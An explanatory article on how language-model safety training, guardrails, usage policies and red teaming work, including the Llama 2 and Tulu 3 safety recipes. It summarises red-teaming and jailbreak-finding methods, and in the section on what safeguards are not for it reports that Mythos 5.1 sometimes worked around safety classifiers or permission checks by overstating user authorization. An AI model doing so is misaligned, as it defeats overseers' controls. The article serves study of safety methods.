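# Safety fine-tuning and guardrails in language models: what they protect against and how they can be circumvented

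## Where safety training and guardrails come in the making of a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The companies that build these models want them to answer questions, write code and hold a conversation, but also to withhold some kinds of help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Guardrails are safeguards outside the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), such as filters, monitors and rules about who may use what. Developers typically use both, because neither is reliable alone. Much of what each can and cannot do depends on the stage at which it is added.

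### From predicting text to following instructions

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token a little better. This gives the model broad knowledge but no particular policy for using it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize it but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Dangerous knowledge raises the same problem, because a network that has picked up chemistry from textbooks has no built-in rule about which chemistry to explain to whom.

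*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed account of the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3, its pretrained model at the time, to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning.

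Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model towards the answers that people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. With rankings for 33,000 prompts, they trained a second network, the reward model, to score answers. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point gap means a probability of about 73% that the rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards answers that scored well.

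This training had a large effect and took little computing compared with pretraining. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### What the training maximises

This method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective fits on one line:

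maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer to it. The reward model gives that answer the score r(x, y), and E denotes the average over many prompts and over the answers that the model in training generates. That model is π, and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to answer y given prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the instruction-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

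Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the model would drift towards whatever odd text earns a high score. A reward model roughly approximates human judgement and is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) set the strength of the penalty, β, to 0.05 as standard and lowered it to 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit.

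The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the solution makes the better answer about seven times as likely as the other; with β at 0.0325, about 22 times. Preference optimisation reweights the answers the model could already produce by multiplying each one's old probability by a positive number, so a bad score reduces the probability of a harmful answer but never brings it to zero.

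Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this formula so that the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one serves as the reward. The developer can then train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In theory, this reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### What preference data leave out

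The model learns from the comparisons people collect. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI's developer interface. Text generation made up 45.6% of the uses, open question answering 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. Contractors also marked answers that contained violence, gave harmful advice or failed to discourage self-harm or terrorism. Such answers were too rare for the team to find statistically significant differences between its models.

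If, for illustration, one request in 10,000 were seriously dangerous, a set of 33,000 prompts would contain about three, so the reward model would have almost no examples of the requests where a wrong answer does the most harm. The KL term would not help, because it only keeps the model close to an earlier version that was trained on just as few of them.

More data would not solve every problem, because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed most instructions even where that could lead to real harm, which the team thought was perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size because it was better at following instructions.

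The raters also could not easily say what counted as harmful. For a while the team had them judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but gave this up because it took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. Abusive text, for example, does damage in a chatbot but is useful to an engineer building an abuse detector, and a rater who sees only one prompt and two answers cannot tell who is asking. Knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccines but might also help someone modify a dangerous microbe.

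How much a dangerous answer matters depends on uplift, which is what the model adds to the harm a person could do with other available tools. Repeating a paragraph from a public encyclopaedia adds little. Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline, and developers do not always compare with a world without AI. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

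Developers fill the gap in the data by seeking out the requests that customers rarely send. In red teaming, people or other models try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault. Much of this work is looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs or ways of using a model that get past its safeguards. Developers can then use what the red team finds for safety fine-tuning, which need not take many examples. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes one small model whose safety training used about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 plainly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. About the same number of demonstrations first taught GPT-3 to follow instructions.

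### In the weights and around them

Safety fine-tuning changes the model itself. Zong and colleagues showed that copying some of a safety-trained model's weights into another model can transfer its refusals. They picked 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart without that training answered, then copied the weights of the feed-forward layers from the first model into the second. The second model then refused 27 of the 30. On two other sets of prompts, it refused 19 and 17. It also picked up some of the trained model's mistakes, refusing 11 of 30 harmless prompts that it had answered before. The team tested only two pairs of small models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large ones.

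Guardrails are part of the system in which a model runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and alter, therefore gets its trained refusals but not the filters that its developer runs on its own servers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a similar distinction. It classes the filtering of pretraining data and all later training as model-level safeguards, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards. Tests before release help developers decide whether and how to deploy a model.

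Anthropic's two current products, Fable and Mythos, clearly show the difference between safety training and guardrails. They share identical weights. Fable is open to all customers and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the November versions keep this arrangement. On Anthropic's cyber tests, the guardrails fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8, although its underlying network was the company's strongest to date. Because of its training, Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

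The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message. It sits outside the model's weights, and anyone who runs the model can change it, but it works only because training has taught the model to follow such instructions. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

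### Two requests on their way through

Suppose one user of Fable 5.1 asks why their bread came out flat, and another asks for working code to break into a hospital's computers. Both have ordinary accounts, and the same system prompt precedes both messages.

The baker's question passes the safeguards easily. As the model processes it, a probe checks the network's internal activations for signs of a cyber topic and finds none. A probe is a small detector that needs little compute. Because of instruction tuning and preference optimisation, the model replies with a list of likely causes instead of more questions about bread.

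The request about the hospital could in principle have failed much earlier, because developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use material would make a model much less useful for science, medicine and security, so it is safer to assume that the model has learned a good deal about breaking into computers. The probe flags the request and passes it to a classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or harmful. The classifier uses both the conversation and the probe's result, and blocks the request. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, the request then goes to a fallback model, Opus 4.8, which is less capable and has its own safety training.

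If the classifier misses the request, Fable may still refuse it because of its safety training. That training can fail, and Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. After that, only monitoring is left. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's older GovAI overview for policymakers, describes how a provider can warn users whose requests keep tripping a filter, restrict their access, or ban them. Because these steps come after the requests, they protect later victims better than the first.

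A security consultant hired by the hospital to test its defences might type nearly the same words as the burglar, and Fable's classifiers would probably block that request too. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these errors and directs such users to a verification programme.

### Why it is not a tidy final stage

In published training recipes, safety work is spread across several stages rather than added at the end. Data filtering comes before the model has learned anything. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the example answers for supervised fine-tuning already include refusals, so safety training begins at the same stage as instruction following. The stages also affect one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training made their model worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they reversed most of the decline by mixing ordinary pretraining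 text into the reinforcement learning.

Developers can also repeat this process. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a developer can repeatedly collect fresh comparisons on the newest model, train a new reward model on them and then train the language model again. Red teamers attack the result, and their findings, along with jailbreaks that turn up in real use, go into the next round. Developers improve guardrails in the same way. Anthropic, for example, trained its cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges and then kept adding attacks from its automated red teamers.

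Today's leading developers mostly do not disclose how they order these steps. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long but has only one short paragraph on post-training. It says that after pretraining, the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" meant to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave. Two months later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, found no meaningful change in the new card's training summary, which he covers in one sentence of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

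The 2022 recipe remains useful for understanding the parts, but it is a poor guide to how any current company combines them. Some of it survives at Anthropic, which still uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic does not say how much of the finished model's behaviour comes from these workers' judgements and how much from the constitution.

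## The kinds of harm the safeguards are meant to prevent

A developer has to decide what counts as harmful before it can train a model to refuse requests or a filter to block them. Most developers publish these decisions in a usage policy, which customers accept, and add detail in each model's system card. Safeguards enforce only some of these rules. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to open a second account to get around a ban, which refusal training cannot prevent. Filters also block some requests that the policy allows, so a blocked request does not necessarily mean that the user broke a rule.

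### Where the policies agree and differ

Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a third-party summary. Its ban on weapons covers conventional arms and the software that aims them, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also prohibits breaking into computers, sexually exploiting children, promoting suicide or eating disorders, supporting violent extremism, committing fraud, running covert influence campaigns and tracking people without their consent. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that, in thinking about such rules, the company considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, harm to people's autonomy, and how likely and widespread the misuse would be.

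OpenAI's list is shorter but covers many of the same harms. The part of its *Usage policies* (2025) on protecting people prohibits weapons development, terrorism, harassment, non-consensual intimate content, illicit goods, and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI has since replaced that version.

Elon Musk's company xAI trains its model to refuse requests "with a clear intent to violate the law" without refusing merely sensitive or controversial ones, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). This aim is narrower than Anthropic's, since much of what Anthropic prohibits is legal in many countries, such as erotic chat or content that idealizes a particular body weight. A test of clear intent does little to stop someone who hides the purpose of a question. xAI adds an input filter that blocks requests for restricted knowledge in chemistry and biology.

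The companies also differ in how they treat adults and teenagers. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content for everyone and limits its chat site to people aged 18 or over. OpenAI admits teenagers, and its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a system that estimates a user's age. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the under-18 version, which has less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Adults would be able to verify their age to use features meant for them.

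Anthropic's rules on surveillance are broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, as ConductAtlas' *Usage policies* summarizes it, prohibited predicting crime from personal traits alone and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Anthropic prohibits all predictive policing, along with any suggestion about whom to investigate, arrest or release, and allows emotion recognition only for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI required its prior approval for national security and intelligence work, while Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government agency's mission and legal powers. The public rules are therefore a limited guide to what either company's government customers can do.

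A business may use Claude to help screen job applicants or recommend a medical treatment, but a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the individual concerned must be told that AI was involved. These rules guard against customers relying too much on the model, rather than against customers who want to hurt someone.

### What the safeguard should do in each case

Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping someone design a chemical weapon or write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. A polite explanation may be welcome, but a refusal works if it gives the person nothing useful for either task.

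Safeguards against child sexual abuse material also include detection and reporting. Anthropic bans such material even in fiction and roleplay, and reports what it finds to the authorities. It compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known abuse material. OpenAI filters such material out of its training data and uses detection tools and blocklists from child-protection organisations.

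A blanket refusal to discuss child abuse would fail parents, teachers and survivors. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 often referred people to resources for reporting abuse or recovering from it. In some longer conversations, however, it accepted an academic or protective reason for asking and described in detail how groomers operate. Anthropic judged that this would not meaningfully help abusers because the protective literature contains the same detail. That is a reasonable point about the information, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on what is already published.

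A flat refusal can harm someone who is talking about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond, partly to keep it from refusing to engage or misinterpreting what someone meant. Claude should withhold methods but respond with care and direct the person to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI routes conversations that show acute distress to models it has chosen for the purpose. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when its systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm.

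This makes success harder to define than for weapons. Anthropic's reviewers were pleased that Mythos 5.1 asked people directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor, but unhappy that it sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way to get relief, even in answers that discouraged it. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless answers to more than 99% of single risky messages but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only about 60% of longer simulated conversations.

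An estimate of someone's daily calorie needs is ordinary health information, but it can become a harmful benchmark for a person with an eating disorder. Mythos 5.1 still tended to calculate these figures for people who were restricting their food, mostly to persuade them to eat more.

Drug use may be the clearest case where two protective aims conflict. In one test, the model declined to give an injection dose and then explained in detail how to inject more safely. A harm-reduction worker might approve of that answer, but Anthropic graded many like it as failures because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Anthropic says it grades conservatively to see more kinds of failure.

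The model should refuse to produce violent extremist propaganda or help a violent extremist organisation recruit, but it should still explain an extremist ideology to a student or a journalist. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than the previous model to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as academic or historical.

Fraud and influence operations are difficult in another way, because each piece of the work can look ordinary. A fake grassroots campaign needs copy-editing, translation and a posting schedule, just as a real one does. The harm comes from deception about who is speaking, often across many accounts. In one Anthropic test, the model helped with a social-media campaign's legitimate messaging but declined to produce the coordinated schedule or the fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. A filter that reads one message at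 a time would miss much of this, so Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find abuse that shows only across an account's activity.

Whether Anthropic permits surveillance depends largely on consent. It allows a bank to screen an account for fraud if the customer has agreed, and a consumer app to track people who have opted in. It prohibits using similar analysis to follow someone who has not agreed. The data and code might be the same in both cases, so the safeguard has to rely on what the user reveals about the purpose.

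### Four tiers of cyber activity

The most detailed published account of dual use covers cybersecurity. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in 2026, it defined four tiers of cybersecurity activity and said how the model's classifiers should treat each.

| Tier | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
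| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Installing security patches | Allow, with occasional blocks by mistake |

The tiers rank activities by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. Even the prohibited tier includes things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade security software. Anthropic blocks these activities because they appear often in real attacks and can do great damage. The precaution in the low-risk row is the safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that a classifier is deliberately set to block. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more legitimate ones.

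Anthropic originally assigned the search for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker in, to different risk tiers depending on what other models could do. Looking for a flaw was low-risk if widely available models could find it and high-risk if only Fable could, because a criminal would then gain something unavailable elsewhere. Fixing a flaw that someone had already identified was benign.

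This principle makes sense but is awkward to apply, since a classifier would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. In September, Anthropic adopted a simpler distinction for Fable 5.1. The model may look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but its safeguards still block it from looking for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form. Defenders usually have the source code for their own programs, which attackers often lack. The rule will be wrong in some cases, and Anthropic acknowledges that people also examine binaries for innocent reasons, but a classifier can probably tell source code from a binary.

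### How authorisation changes the judgement

Penetration testing is legal if the system's owner has agreed to it and usually a crime otherwise. Anthropic's policy reflects this by permitting security research when the user owns the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is taking part in a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation invites outsiders to report flaws for a reward.

Fable's classifiers nevertheless block much of this permitted work, because the model has only text to go on and anyone can type that they have permission. Training does not reliably solve the problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5, another recent Claude model, to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic says it therefore checks people outside the conversation, through separate verification programmes where organisations working in cybersecurity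 or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### Why biology gets the strictest treatment

When Fable 5 launched, it blocked almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that let through far more everyday health and classroom questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so Fable could not be used for professional drug development. Programmers could already use it for much routine security work.

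The main reason is the scale of the possible harm. xAI also pays more attention to biological weapons than to other risks because it thinks they probably have the greatest potential for harm and that AI may make them much easier to build. When someone discloses a software flaw, the software's owners can usually patch it, and security researchers have long held that such disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. People exposed to a new pathogen have no equally quick remedy.

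Legitimate and dangerous biology can also share many of the same steps. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked all work on dangerous substances would have blocked both, but it would be easy to circumvent if it allowed any request with a medical explanation.

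Anthropic also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This supports the claim that capable people want such weapons, but it less clearly supports the claim that a language model would help them much, because state programmes already have specialists. A model would more clearly help someone with a science degree but no experience of weapons work. Developers try to establish how much a model helps each kind of user before deciding how strong the safeguards need to be.

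### Capability thresholds

A model that cannot correctly explain a dangerous procedure needs fewer safeguards than one that can. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "enabling capability thresholds" and defines them as abilities that could enable extreme harm if a developer released the model without additional safeguards.

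Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main obstacle for a well-funded team trying to develop new weapons.

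Anthropic often tests for these abilities with a version of the model without trained refusals, because a refusal would look like a lack of knowledge. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set for a notable score. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. They found that it made errors of scale, overstated what its designs could do and rarely produced new ideas.

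Anthropic concluded that the model might have CB-1 abilities and treated it as if it did. Treating it this way requires real-time classifiers, control over who gets exemptions, a bug bounty, plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft. Anthropic also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2.

One exercise shows why the uncertainty is warranted. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise involved only five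 teams and a defensive task, so it is weak evidence about weapons, but it suggests that a model can make up for a lot of missing expertise.

For cyberattacks, a model in Anthropic's Tier 1 gives meaningful help with known techniques but needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model could carry out the whole operation by itself and invent new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, although the model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The attempts targeted known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed.

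Developers may apply safeguards even when a model is below a threshold. Anthropic restricts Fable 5.1's help with advanced biology although it judged the model to be below CB-2, and blocks offensive cyber work although it judged the model to be below Tier 2. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range associated with the upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. A threshold can define when a developer must act, but the developer still chooses the test and interprets the score.

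xAI's reasoning about Grok 4.20 was simpler. The model scored 54% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts, and in response to results like this the company added its chemical and biological filters. On hacking challenges, it was no better than the best existing models, so xAI concluded that it did not substantially increase the risk. That is sound for a single release, but if every developer compared its model only with its rivals' models, a dangerous ability could spread through the whole industry without any one release appearing to add much.

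### What the safeguards are not for

Some things that people call jailbreaks, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, fall outside these categories. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts, does not try to prevent this, and leaves it off its scale of cyber jailbreak severity. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from a company that benchmarks AI models, lists extracting a model's safety policy as a cybersecurity risk to cover in future versions. Anthropic also prohibits training other AI models on Claude's outputs without permission, but that rule has little to do with the harms described here.

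Contested political judgements also fall outside the harms that safeguards are meant to prevent. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement. When Anthropic tests Claude on political subjects, it counts refusals as a fault and checks whether the model treats opposing requests with similar care. Anthropic's policy does prohibit lying to voters about how or when to vote, because the deception is harmful whichever party benefits.

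Safeguards against misuse are also designed for cases where a person makes a harmful request. A model might instead cause harm while pursuing aims of its own, or by going too far on a harmless task. xAI assesses this risk separately as loss of control, and Anthropic covers it in its alignment assessment. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish the user's task, so a filter for malicious requests might not have blocked anything.

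## Turning red-team findings into training data

A usage policy does not by itself change how a model behaves. To train a model to follow the policy, a developer needs examples of requests that lead the model to break it, along with better answers to those requests. Red teams can supply the requests.

### From a bad answer to a retrained model

Suppose a tester assigned to fraud gets a chat model to write a convincing fake bank message asking customers for their passwords. The tester saves the conversation, files it under fraud and rates how serious the answer was. The category determines which part of the policy the corrected answer must follow, and the rating helps the developer decide what to fix first.

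A model trained on one saved conversation might learn to refuse only that exact wording. The developer therefore generates variants, such as the same request about other companies or in other languages. It also adds harmless requests that look similar, such as a request to write a bank's notice warning customers about fake messages.

Some variants are more useful for training than others. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, had a small Llama 3 model answer 5,000 adversarial prompts 64 times each, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts, so there was nothing to correct. It always failed on five and sometimes failed on the other 2,388, for which the team could use one of the model's own safe answers as the training target. With harmless prompts mixed in, training on the hardest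 half of the 2,388 reduced the success rate of attacks on a separate test from 11.5% to 5.1%, compared with 7.9% for a random half.

People can also write the better answers, or rank several of the model's answers to train a reward model. The developer mixes these examples into the next round of training, then tests the new model on the original prompt, on prompts that were not in the training data and on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. A model that refuses the original request but complies with a reworded version needs more varied examples. If it refuses to write the bank's warning, it needs more examples of harmless requests. The saved conversations can also help train classifiers.

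### Human testers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this work at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. Seeing two answers gave the crowdworker two chances to find a bad one, and the choice gave the team a labelled pair for training a reward model.

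The testers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. They attacked models of three sizes, up to 52 billion weights, and did not know which one they were talking to. Some models had only a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. These were no harder to attack than models without it, although the same prompt had seemed effective in the team's earlier tests with fixed questions.

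The reward model helped more. In one setup, the system generated 16 answers and showed the tester only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. This system was the hardest to attack, but the team thought it was often harmless only because it was evasive. In another setup, the team used the reward model for reinforcement learning, and larger models trained this way were harder to attack.

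The labels were less reliable than the dataset's size suggests. The team deliberately let the testers decide what counted as harmful. When three reviewers and the original tester rated the success of 1,000 attacks, their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so a reward model trained on such data mostly learns what a few dozen people found harmful.

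### Models as testers

Earlier in 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues had automated much of the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The chatbot, which used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, gave offensive answers to 18,444 of half a million questions, or 3.7%.

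The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing out offensive answers. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it kept exploiting one weakness. Automated and human testers also seemed to find different problems. Of the questions that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method and at most 19% of those produced after reinforcement learning.

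Later research has tried to make automated tests more varied. *ReSI* (2026) describes two methods. One gives the attacking model an extra reward for novelty, and the other, Rainbow Teaming, searches for attacks across many risk categories and styles. For small models, *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a simpler filter that discards new test prompts that are too similar to old ones.

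Researchers have also combined attack and repair in one loop. In MART, one model writes prompts that get unsafe answers from a target model, which then trains on safe answers to those prompts before the next round. Newer methods use reinforcement learning to train attacker and defender against each other. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the model that judges the answers, on the grounds that fixed criteria often led the attacker away from the defender's actual weaknesses.

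This process depends heavily on the classifier that judges the model's outputs. Perez and colleagues pointed out that a classifier will miss failures involving any kind of harm it does not recognise. If the same classifier also supplies the reward, the model can learn to score well without becoming safer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a precaution against this. After safety training on a small model, the team evaluated the results with two other models instead of its own Qwen3Guard classifier.

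### The Llama 2 recipe

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, is the fullest public account of safety fine-tuning at a large company. The models are now old, but the report shows how the parts of the process work together.

Meta's annotators first acted as red teamers, writing prompts they thought would lead to unsafe answers, and then wrote the answers the model should have given. Under the guidelines, these answers were supposed to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks and add further information if possible, rather than just refuse. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

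The annotators then compared pairs of answers. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. In 47% both answers were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe, so the annotator could only pick the less bad one. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators slightly more often than the helpfulness model did (64.5% against 62.8%). The gap was somewhat larger where annotators thought one answer was significantly better (94.3% against 89.9%). Using the safety model for everything would have made helpfulness judgments clearly less accurate, since it agreed with annotators on 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons, against 63.2% for the helpfulness model.

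During reinforcement learning, *Llama 2* used this rule to choose between the two scores for an answer y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if x has a safety tag or R_s(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise

R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers, and for these the reward is the safety score alone. For untagged prompts, the reward is the helpfulness score unless the safety score is very low, in which case the reward is the safety score. For example, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.2, but only 0.1 if its safety score is 0.1. Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted the usual KL penalty.

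On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. The tags partly compensate for the missed answers, but an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could still earn a high reward if its safety score was slightly too high.

Meta also used context distillation. The team put a short safety instruction before an adversarial prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Instructions written for a particular risk category worked better than general ones. The method improved bad answers but could make good ones vague, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

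To measure the effect of more safety data, Meta trained six versions of the model. Each used about 900,000 helpfulness examples and a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which Meta thought was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

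While using the models, the team noticed a side effect that didn't show up in the averages. Versions trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about one in 2,000 prompts from the helpfulness tests, but the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous.

More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They recorded the risk area of each conversation and rated its severity on a five-point scale, and Meta used the data in further training. Testers initially each found an average of 1.8 prompts per hour that made the smallest model break its safety rules, but after several rounds they found only 0.45. On average, each new version refused 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous round.

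### A later open recipe

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models without a separate safety reward model. The team took its safety prompts from datasets that combine real conversations, synthetic requests and prompts written by annotators. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning concerned safety or other requests that a model should not simply fulfil. The team then used direct preference optimisation, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

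The institute's published experiments make the effect of the safety data easier to see. When the team left these data out of supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores hardly changed. The team had removed training prompts that overlapped with its tests, so the difference should not come from memorised test questions.

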